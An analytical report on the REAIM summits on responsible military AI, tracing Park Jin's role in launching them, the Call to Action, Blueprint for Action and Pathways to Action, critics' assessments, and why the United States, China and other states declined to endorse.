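# The REAIM summits on military AI that Park Jin helped launch: outcomes and criticisms

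## What did Park Jin help to start, and what did the first summit produce?

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first one in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023, when Park Jin was South Korea's foreign minister. Later summits met in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and Nairobi is to host a fourth on 7–8 April 2027. Each summit so far has issued an outcome document: the Call to Action (The Hague), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul) and the Pathways to Action (A Coruña). States that endorse a document declare political support for it but take on no legal duty. The series is separate from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which dealt with civilian AI.

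### Military AI beyond weapons

Most public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces also use AI in other ways. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, wrote in a 2024 article on the website of HCSS, a Dutch security think tank, that established uses include autonomous vehicles, intelligence and surveillance, cyber operations, command and control, disaster relief and logistics.

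Decision support is the hardest of these to classify. A decision-support program combines data from many sources and proposes options to a commander, sometimes including targets. The Government of the Netherlands wrote in *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024) that faster analysis may make operations more precise, but that biased training data and weak oversight may lead to bad judgments and needless destruction. A program that suggests a target and leaves the decision to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, but it can still influence who gets killed. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots cited a system that Israel used in Gaza to suggest human targets and systems that the United States used in Iraq and Syria to identify military objects.

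In a letter of 26 January 2023, Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren argued for a wider forum because UN expert talks on autonomous weapons do not cover most military uses of AI. The letter is part of *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), a file of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The ministers expected AI to be decisive for data analysis, decision support and intelligence work. They also wanted companies and universities to take part, because most AI development happens in the civilian sector.

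The organisers took care not to overlap with the UN's work. Their invitation to prospective speakers, the Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022), left concerns about autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora". Some of the sessions were about autonomous weapons anyway.

South Korea's motives are less well documented, though Park's speech, discussed below, gives some of them. Another was diplomatic standing. The Dutch ambassador in Seoul, Joanne Doornewaard, said at an embassy event that the summit showed how smaller and medium-sized countries can start an international discussion (Kang, 2023, *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*).

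### How a summit works

A REAIM summit is part trade conference and part diplomatic meeting. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes two tracks in The Hague: two days of public panels, and a closed meeting on the second day where 80 states were represented, many by ministers.

Outside organisations ran most of the open sessions. They applied with a proposal in autumn 2022, paid for their own speakers' travel, and got their logo on the summit's website in return. Topics included drone swarms, AI in nuclear command and control, bias, and the division of work between soldiers and machines. Companies demonstrated products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub", universities held an academic forum, and a fictional film about an AI-assisted operation introduced the plenary debates. Around 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part. The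 Seoul summit kept the format the following year, with 47 breakout sessions and a ministerial roundtable.

The outcome document came from governments. Dutch ministers told parliament in a letter of 23 June 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023) that they had consulted a group of countries from all regions for a year and a half, and that the text also reflected conversations with business, academics and civil society. Wichuta Teeratanabodee, an analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, objected in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2023) that companies and non-governmental organisations took no part in discussing or drafting the document. Both accounts can be true if the organisers listened to these groups beforehand and then left the wording to states. That would be less participation than the term "multi-stakeholder",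 used throughout the summit's literature, might suggest.

### Park's closing speech

Park spoke at the close of the summit on 16 February. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (Park, 2023), he thanked the Dutch and cited the film *Terminator* as a cautionary tale about unintended consequences, then made a more specific argument.

Park mainly argued that because AI was developing fast, governments had to "prepare and act before it is too late". He said this mattered especially to South Korea because of North Korea's growing nuclear and missile programmes. He did not explain the connection, and a hostile neighbour is a reason both to want limits on military AI and to adopt it quickly.

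Park then gave two reasons why controlling military AI would be harder than earlier arms control. First, AI is mainly "invisible software, not visible hardware". Inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a program, and the same code may serve a hospital or an army. Second, there will be political tension between states that already have the technology and those that do not. Because AI matters so much to ordinary economies, latecomers will have "natural reservations" about any control that stops them from developing their own.

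Park said South Korea would try to draw political attention to the responsible military use of AI and bring together governments, companies, civil society and academics, using its experience of hosting international meetings on nuclear security and cyberspace. It would discuss AI at its own annual security forum later in 2023 and host the second REAIM summit in cooperation with the Netherlands. He called responsible use a political matter as well as a technical one. He asked partners to support the Call to Action and welcomed the separate US-led Political Declaration on military AI, but did not ask for a treaty or a ban.

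Park's speech provides a fair set of aims for judging the process later. He wanted lasting political attention, a dialogue that included people outside government, wide support for the Call, and action to "prevent wrong uses of AI in the military domain". A well-attended new summit does much to achieve attention and dialogue, and a list of endorsing states is a rough measure of support. Preventing wrong uses is much harder because it depends on what armed forces do, and Park neither defined a wrong use nor set a date. His remark about latecomers implies a further test, whether states without advanced AI industries come to see the process as theirs. In their June letter, the Dutch ministers added the most ambitious aim, which was to reach international agreements on norms for military AI, built on existing international law.

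### Who deserves credit

The idea was Dutch and predated Park's time in office. In April 2019 a member of the lower house proposed a motion, *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* (Koopmans, 2019), calling on the government to work with like-minded countries towards a treaty or other binding international rules on cheap new weapons that were capable of mass killing and not covered by existing treaties. That September the cabinet told the house that it would hold an international conference in the coming year. The conference eventually took place in 2023, and ministers presented it as their response to the motion. By then the subject had shifted from new weapons of mass destruction to military AI in general, and the conference produced a non-binding text.

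South Korea joined late in the preparations. According to the Dutch letter of January 2023, the Netherlands had approached Seoul and found it willing to co-host. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Mark Rutte had settled the arrangement in a joint statement when they met on 17 November 2022 (Government of the Netherlands, *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap*, 2022). Hoekstra, who hosted the summit with Ollongren, announced the Call to Action and a Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body to advise on rules.

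Park co-hosted the summit in The Hague and publicly committed South Korea to hosting a second one. The Dutch ministers counted that commitment among the summit's concrete results because it kept military AI on the political agenda. Without another host, the event might well have remained a single large conference. It is unclear from the public record how far the decision was Park's and how far it was Yoon's.

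Park was no longer minister when the second summit met. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Former Ministers* dates his term from 12 May 2022 to 10 January 2024. According to *Impact Player*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, Yoon named the diplomat Cho Tae-yul on 19 December 2023 to succeed Park, who was preparing to run for the National Assembly. Cho took over on 12 January and led the Seoul summit that September. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he credited the Netherlands with "visionary leadership" in launching REAIM and described South Korea as an early champion of it, which seems about right. He presented the Blueprint for Action at the closing session.

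### What the Call to Action contains

The Call (REAIM, 2023) is a four-page document with a short preamble and 25 numbered points. More than 50 states endorsed it, including the United States and China. Sixteen points state shared views, and the other nine, under the heading "Our call to action", list what the endorsers want done.

In the shared views, endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what AI will do across the military domain. They also accept that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause harm by accident if it adopts AI before enough research and testing. They affirm that the collection and use of data should be consistent with international law, and that military personnel should understand the limits of the systems they use, including biases in the data. They undertake to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable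 for decisions", and later stress human oversight while "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That qualification is significant because speed is a major reason armies want AI.

The requests to states are milder. The Call invites them to build knowledge through research and training, and to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. It encourages the sharing of good practice. It also calls on companies to promote responsible use and share their policies, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The firmest commitment in this part is to continue the global dialogue. The text sets no deadlines or reporting duties, creates no follow-up body, and does not contain the word "weapon".

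### What critics missed in it, and how the organisers replied

Campaigners criticised that last omission most. Safe Ground, an Australian group, complained to Gizmodo that the Call mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor any prohibitions or obligations concerning them (*Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’*, 2023). Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, thought the text might be harmful as well as inadequate. She said it let states develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and asked where the enforcement mechanism was (Sterling, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Reuters, 2023). She told Courthouse News that the extra language also made the path to a binding instrument less clear.

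The Call's preamble names "unintended escalation" among worldwide concerns, but the Call contains no measure to deal with it. The critics in the Reuters report were therefore only partly right to say that it failed to address the risk that AI could escalate a conflict.

Teeratanabodee's criticism was friendlier and more useful for judging the later summits. She accepted that even non-binding agreement is hard to reach, but thought that merely inviting states to write national strategies was too weak when everyone already knew a second summit was coming. She suggested that supporters of the Call could have promised to draw up roadmaps, and that their progress could have been checked in Seoul. She also thought the text treated all military AI alike, when rules for killer robots should differ from rules for supply software.

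Four days after the summit, Hammelburg, a Dutch member of parliament, asked the country's ministers why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons and strongly regulate AI in the defence industry. The ministers replied on 11 April that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject on the political agenda, improve understanding and contribute to stronger regulation in time (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*). They considered this goal amply met, and cited the attendance figures. On a ban, they said that few states would negotiate outside the UN talks, which include all the major military powers, and that a treaty without those powers might not work. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), an internal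 memo of 21 April, likewise states that binding agreements make sense only if enough countries support them.

This is a reasonable answer to Hammelburg, because including a ban in the text would almost certainly have lost some of the governments whose presence made the summit worth holding. It is a much weaker answer to Teeratanabodee, who had not asked for a ban or anything else binding. The ministers' reasoning does not explain why a voluntary document could not include a timetable or a promise to report back. The US Political Declaration, presented at the same summit and also voluntary, already had 12 specific guidelines for military use.

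Alongside the Call, the ministers announced funding for regional workshops to train officials on the possibilities and risks of military AI and the law that already applies to it, and regional meetings to prepare the next summit's agenda. They also promised to stay in touch with countries that had not yet endorsed the Call. In the April memo, the goal for South Korea was a further concrete step towards international norms.

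## What did the 2024 Seoul summit achieve, and what is a non-binding text worth?

South Korea co-hosted the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024 with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. According to Lee's Reuters report, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, 96 states sent government representatives. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), counted 61 states supporting the Blueprint for Action at the close. A year later, the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) gave the number as 63 in *Responsible by Design* (2025), so a couple of states probably joined after the summit.

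In the first half of the year, the organisers had held regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online for Europe and North America. Officials from 12 countries besides the hosts, including China and India, attended the Asian meeting (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27*, 2024). Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), thought inclusiveness was perhaps the consultations' most important feature, because smaller and poorer countries got a voice and a chance to work out their own positions. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam all took part in the Asian meeting, but Harjani's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) names only three Southeast Asian endorsers: Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines.

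### From the Call to the Blueprint

REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 points in three parts. Six concern AI's effect on international peace and security, six concern responsible use in practice, and eight concern future governance.

The Blueprint improves on the Call to Action most clearly by separating some uses of AI from others. It lists five that may deserve particular attention from policymakers: AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat operations, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. This partly answers Teeratanabodee's complaint that the Call treated all military AI alike, but the Blueprint sets no specific rules for any of the five uses.

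The Blueprint's language on human responsibility is also firmer than the Call's. Endorsers of the Call undertook to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions. The Blueprint states that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", and that human involvement should include measures on judgement and control over the use of force. It also omits the Call's caveat about limited human time and capacity. However, it requires only "appropriate" involvement, which leaves each army to decide how much is appropriate.

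The Blueprint encourages states to develop effective procedures for legal reviews of new weapons, which the Call did not mention. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the Protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Harjani considered legal review one of the Blueprint's three most promising points, along with human control over nuclear weapons and data governance. He also noted that few states have the capacity for these reviews, that the Protocol does not define how to carry them out, and that general-purpose software is much harder to assess than a missile.

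The Blueprint is arguably weaker than the Call on data. In 2023 the endorsers affirmed that militaries should handle data in ways consistent with international law, with adequate protection and quality controls from the early design phase. The Blueprint omits that standard. Its endorsers instead acknowledged a need for "further discussions on adequate data governance mechanisms", on topics from collection to deletion that the Call had largely covered already.

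### Deadlines, reporting and money

The Blueprint contains no deadlines, no duty to report and no consequence for a state that ignores it. The word "verification" appears twice, once about AI as a tool for monitoring arms control agreements and once about the engineering tests that a system should pass. Neither use refers to checking whether states follow the Blueprint.

The Blueprint uses the verb "commit" three times, for further discussions on measures for responsible AI, stronger cooperation on capacity-building, and continued dialogue. In its opening sentence, however, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders" to do everything that follows, so on a strict reading they are only inviting themselves and others to make these commitments. The text is firmest where it requires AI applications to comply with international law, an obligation states already have.

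Harjani's criticism was mainly about resources. He accepted that a binding agreement might not come soon, if ever, and called the Blueprint an important step in building norms. But it gave no guidance on implementation and created no institution to which states could commit money or staff. He thought it would not advance the governance of military AI without such commitments. He suggested working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and a wider mandate for the Global Commission, paid for by the endorsing states. He also thought many governments would rather fund regional work than a global body over which they had less influence.

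Before the third summit, Vestner and Cleobury similarly called the Blueprint "light on how to operationalize the various actions" in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. They reported that the summit's organisers had recognised the problem. Singapore's Ministry of Defence, in *Dr Ng* (2024), credited the Blueprint with practical guidelines. But the closest it comes to guidelines is a list of measures for states to discuss, such as testing protocols, national oversight and training programmes, and it does not explain how to set up any of them. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), foreign minister Cho described the Blueprint as "just the beginning" and said that measures for implementation still had to be developed.

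### The case for a voluntary text

Voluntary texts are quick to produce. The Blueprint came 19 months after the Call, while the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which Harjani dates from 2016, have yet to produce a treaty. Voluntary texts may also attract governments that would never sign a treaty. Brianna Rosen's article *From Principles to Action* (Carnegie Council, 2024) quotes Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who defended the Blueprint as "an incremental step forward" and warned that many countries might not engage if the process moved too fast. In the same article, Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, complained that companies were selling the systems under discussion just outside the summit's doors. Both have a point, since REAIM moves faster than treaty-making but more slowly than the arms market.

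More than a third of the governments present did not endorse the Blueprint, which weakens the argument about breadth, especially since Rosen thought its principles were the lowest common denominator of what the participants could agree on. Those governments cannot have been avoiding a legal duty, because the Blueprint imposed none. A treaty with the same content would presumably have attracted even fewer states.

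Rosen's best argument for soft law comes from drone warfare. She wrote that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may do more in practice than regulation to maintain ethical limits, and that training is fundamental to making them work. This is plausible, but her examples mostly apply within a military, where a soldier who breaks a rule of engagement can be punished. Nobody has similar power over a state that has endorsed the Blueprint. The drone example therefore supports REAIM only if the summits' texts lead governments to write such rules for their own forces.

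### Has any state changed its policy?

No clear public example has emerged of a state changing its military AI policy because of REAIM. The closest evidence is in a UNIDIR report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), which covers five further regional consultations held in 2025. States in all regions reported that since 2024 they had developed, reviewed or begun to implement national AI strategies and frameworks for defence, and they described good practices in procurement and legal review. Afina takes this progress as a sign of the "catalytic effect" of sustained regional dialogue.

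The claim is believable, especially for smaller ministries that had nobody working on the subject before they were invited, but the evidence is thin. The states were reporting on themselves at meetings organised by REAIM's hosts, and the report's summary does not name a state or trace a particular strategy to the summits. South Korea and Spain paid for the study, and UNIDIR was describing the effect of consultations it had facilitated. Many armed forces would have written an AI strategy in these years without REAIM because they were buying AI. A policy document that cited the Blueprint as the reason for a new rule, or an official's account of what the ministry had done differently, would be much better evidence.

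The United States offers some evidence against a lasting effect. It endorsed both the Call and the Blueprint. In January 2026 its defence department, now called the Department of War, released an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits constraints to "any lawful use". A new administration can turn away from a treaty too, but it normally has to withdraw formally, which these non-binding texts did not require.

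### The Global Commission's advice and the Pathways to Action

The Global Commission, which Yun Byung-se chaired, tried to turn the summit texts into practical guidance. Its 17 other members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. The commission's September 2025 report contains three guiding principles and five core recommendations. Its central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage instead of checking for it at the end.

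REAIM's Pathways to Action, the outcome document of the 2026 summit, has 28 paragraphs and is far more practical than the Blueprint. Nine of them cover measures that states should take at the national level, such as training personnel before they use a system in operations, keeping audit trails, setting up ways to report incidents, and limiting each system to the defined uses for which they have tested it. The text also encourages each government to designate a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". An outsider could check whether a defence ministry has appointed one, but could not check compliance with most of the Blueprint in this way.

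In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Harjani and his colleague Mei Ching Liu found that the Pathways generally reflected the Commission's three principles but only two of its five core recommendations. The table shows their finding alongside the text.

| Core recommendation of GC REAIM | Included, according to RSIS? | What the Pathways contains |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Yes (paragraphs 8–10) | Compliance with law, responsible design and accountability, but no list of unlawful uses |
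| Agree in binding form that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No mention of nuclear weapons |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, based on training and testing | Yes (paragraphs 12, 15 and 19–21) | These measures, plus training, legal reviews and audit trails in paragraphs 13, 16 and 18 |
| Establish a permanent dialogue, with a yearly REAIM meeting as a building block | No | A request to "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry, but no schedule or permanent body |
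| Create a centrally coordinated expert network | No | Regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contact points |

The count of two out of five is right if the test is whether the text contains what the Commission proposed. It is slightly too strict on the expert network, because paragraph 24 gives much of the same work to regional centres, which is close to what Harjani himself had recommended a year earlier. It is also slightly too lenient on the first recommendation, because the Commission wanted states to translate legal principles in enough detail to identify unlawful uses of AI, and the Pathways identifies none.

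The Pathways therefore addresses much of the complaint about missing guidance, but not the complaint about resources, since it contains no funding commitments. It also sets no dates and does not require states to report to each other on what they have done. Incident reporting is part of each state's own record-keeping, and states share information about their policies voluntarily and only "where consistent with national security".

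Only 40 of the 85 states that attended had endorsed the Pathways when Harjani and Liu wrote, and the United States and China were not among them. The text's detail may have put some states off, but the summit also met months later than planned, and relations between Washington and Europe had become much worse, so these figures are not enough to tell how much the wording mattered.

*Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the next summit, in Nairobi, would move from policy discussions to implementation. Cho had promised much the same in Seoul, and the governments in A Coruña declared that the time for implementation had come. The Nairobi summit seems to have moved from 7–8 April 2027 to 14–15 April, the dates Kenya's Ministry of Defence gave in October 2026 in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial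 Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*.

### Industry and the risk of regulatory capture

Companies build most of the systems, so putting these texts into practice depends heavily on them. The last four paragraphs of the Pathways concern cooperation with industry, academia and civil society. Participants in the 2025 consultations told UNIDIR that companies shape military AI decisively through design, data, testing and maintenance (Afina).

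That closeness worries Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture*, which SIPRI published on 26 November 2026, describes a form of capture in which industry's participation becomes undue influence over policies, norms and standards. It names REAIM as a forum that has included industry since 2023, and cites the Pathways as a text that urges closer links. The warning covers multilateral talks on military AI in general, including those at the UN, and naming REAIM as a place where capture could happen does not show that it has happened there.

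The public record shows that companies had plenty of access to the REAIM process, but evidence that they influenced its texts is harder to find. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Korean companies demonstrated and promoted their products in the lobby of the Seoul summit's hotel on both days. Microsoft, alongside seven governments, supports the UNIDIR programme that facilitates the regional consultations. But Teeratanabodee criticised the first summit for giving companies no part in drafting, and the Pathways describes REAIM as "State-led". The three texts place few demands on companies, which is what one would expect if industry had captured the process. However, they also place few demands on armies, and governments had their own reasons for that.

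Blanchard and Bruun think formal control over decisions will not protect states unless officials know enough to set the terms on which companies take part. By that standard, governments with little technical expertise face the greatest risk. These are the same latecomers whose confidence Park had said any controls would need.

The Commission's central idea carries a related risk. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over reliance*, support attention to humanitarian law at the design stage but warn that states may come to rely too much on industry to make military AI lawful. For example, a supplier's engineers may decide how certain a program must be before it marks a vehicle as a possible target, but the state and its commanders remain legally responsible for attacking that vehicle. The Pathways offers some protection by promoting testing requirements in procurement, but a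 ministry needs its own experts to judge whether a supplier has met them.

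## Which major powers stayed out, and how much does that matter?

The Pathways to Action is the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China has endorsed. Russia, India and Israel have endorsed none of the three outcome documents. States kept endorsing the documents after each summit closed, so the table gives a date for each count.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
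|---|---|---|---|
| States attending | 80 | 96 | 85 |
| States endorsing | 57 (16 February 2023) | 61 (12 September 2024); 63 (September 2025) | 35 (5 February 2026); 40 (26 February 2026); 45 (by July 2026) |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Absent |
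| India | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Israel | Did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |

By the earliest count for each summit, the share of attending states that endorsed fell from 71% to 64% and then to 41%. The last figure may be slightly too low because it relies on Reuters' count of 85 countries in A Coruña, while the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) refers to more than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations together.

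The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes China among the 57 endorsers of the Call to Action. Some press reports get this wrong. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) wrote for Reuters that China had stayed out of both earlier texts.

### The United States

The United States endorsed the first two texts under President Biden and declined the third under President Trump. On 9 January 2026, less than four weeks before the summit in A Coruña, the secretary of war signed a new military AI strategy. In it, the US Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells its leaders to treat moving too slowly as riskier than "imperfect alignment". The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification policies among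 the "blockers" to remove if they slow fielding. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not in statute.

The strategy also uses "responsible AI" to mean models without ideological tuning and without usage policies that would limit lawful military applications, whereas the REAIM texts use the phrase to mean human accountability, testing and compliance with law. A government with these priorities would have had trouble endorsing the Pathways, which asks states to limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it.

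The strategy does not mention REAIM, so the connection is an inference, though a strong one. Vestner and Cleobury drew that inference in Just Security before the summit opened, and expected Washington to take little part. They also pointed to the administration's National Defense Strategy, which dismisses the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

Washington may object to international forums more than to REAIM's principles. In June 2026 Trump signed a directive on AI in national security with safeguards much like those in REAIM's texts. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it orders faster adoption but also requires systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and to preserve clear lines of accountability.

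### China

The Chinese government has not publicly explained why it stopped endorsing. When it endorsed the Call in 2023, it also recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

The day after the Seoul summit, a television journalist asked China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, about the country's attendance. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao listed China's principles for governing AI, such as prudence, a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, and promised that China would remain "open and constructive". Mao did not mention the Blueprint or nuclear weapons. The state-run Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024)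 accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" China's decision, but neither denied the decision nor gave a reason for it.

In A Coruña, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, called on states to keep weapon systems under human control, give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and support the UN's role, according to an official Chinese summary translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The summary also gives no reason for China's decision not to join the declaration.

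Other accounts of China's motives are inferences. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests that US restrictions on advanced chips have made Beijing wary of any framework that might slow its military further, and that Beijing prefers UN-led rules to agreements it sees as Western. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily writer whose article Geopolitechs summarises, thought that China doubted the vague idea of "responsible use" and wanted a mechanism to offset the lead of countries that had developed the technology first.

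Jin's second point resembles Park's warning in 2023 that latecomers would have "natural reservations" about controls, although China is not a typical latecomer. Jin also argued that the declaration was too vague to be worth signing and that it might restrict China's freedom to develop weapons, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

China's preference for the UN is the best-supported explanation, because Chinese officials keep repeating it. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated it at UN talks in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). But China had the same preference in 2023 and endorsed the Call anyway, so this preference does not explain what changed in Seoul.

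### The nuclear provision

A more specific explanation is that the Blueprint mentioned nuclear weapons and the Call had not. The Blueprint, as quoted by Fortune (2024), called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". Just Security reports, without naming a source, that this language was China's main objection. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) offers some support, reporting that the White House had already disclosed that China refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Experts told the outlet that China had signalled support at the UN for human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct official statements about nuclear use.

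Two months later, at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a similar principle, the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the report about Seoul is correct, China was probably not objecting to that basic idea.

The difference in wording may matter. The Blueprint covers all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use, which could include a program's interpretation of early-warning data long before anyone gives an order to fire. The leaders' statement covers only the decision itself, so a government could accept it and still refuse the Blueprint's version. Xi may also have preferred to make the concession directly to a US president, where it could improve relations with the US, instead of at a summit that US allies had organised. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

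The Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons, but China still declined to endorse it. So even if the nuclear provision was the main obstacle in 2024, there must have been another by 2026.

Harjani and Liu, in their RSIS commentary, were not surprised by the omission. They argued that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and pointed to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of 2025, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

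The votes on the resolution do not show that nuclear-armed states reject human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France all have nuclear weapons, and all endorsed the Blueprint with its provision on human control. The resolution went further than the Blueprint by calling on disarmament forums to urgently address AI in nuclear command, control and communications. A government may be willing to keep humans in charge of a launch but unwilling to discuss its command systems with other countries.

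It is unclear who wanted the provision removed from the Pathways. Its removal went against the Global Commission's advice. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had also urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). REAIM lost one of its most specific principles and did not win over Washington or Beijing.

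### Russia, India and Israel

The organisers did not invite Russia to the summit in The Hague, as Just Security reported, or to the one in Seoul. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) attributes the Seoul exclusion to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia probably would not have endorsed the outcomes even if invited, since in December 2025 it voted against the UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored.

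Israel voted against the same resolution. India and Israel both attended the Seoul summit without endorsing the Blueprint. Their positions in the UN talks on autonomous weapons suggest a possible reason. Bruun and colleagues report that both had reservations about the proposed term "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and cite the question of whether it would require such control at every stage from design to use. The REAIM texts apply human responsibility to all of those stages. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its own. However, the nuclear provision cannot explain why they declined the two texts that lack it.

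### Why other states hesitated in 2026

The absence of the great powers seems to have affected other governments. Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about future relations, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a similar argument in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They wrote that governments unsure of their standing with Washington or Beijing find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. They also reported that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to Seoul. Harjani and Liu mentioned European fears in early 2026 that the United States might annex Greenland.

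The official lists allow a rough test of the theory of transatlantic caution. Of the 57 endorsers of the Call, 24 are missing from the 45 names in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*. They include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which border Russia and depend heavily on US protection. Their absence fits the theory, but all four had co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean UN resolution a few months earlier, even though the United States voted against it. Either the dispute over Greenland made them more careful or something in the Pathways put them off.

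Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. A country that expects to fight Russia may not want to promise too much about how it will field new systems. Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar and Yemen are also missing from the list of endorsers, and worries about NATO do not obviously explain their absence.

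The Pathways also gained supporters. Twelve of its 45 endorsers had not endorsed the Call, including Ukraine, Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana and Senegal. Austria, which wants strict rules on autonomous weapons and declined to endorse the Call in 2023, endorsed the Pathways too.

### Can middle powers keep the norms alive?

Vestner and Cleobury were pessimistic in Just Security. They argued that with the United States disengaged and China unlikely to take its place, no major military power was strongly engaged in REAIM. This made it harder to reach a "norm cascade", the point at which so many states accept a standard that the rest follow. They added that because much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States, the Pentagon's demand for models it may use for any lawful purpose could affect what American suppliers offer other armed forces.

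In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" (Waldersee) because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. He thought how fast Russia and China were moving made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

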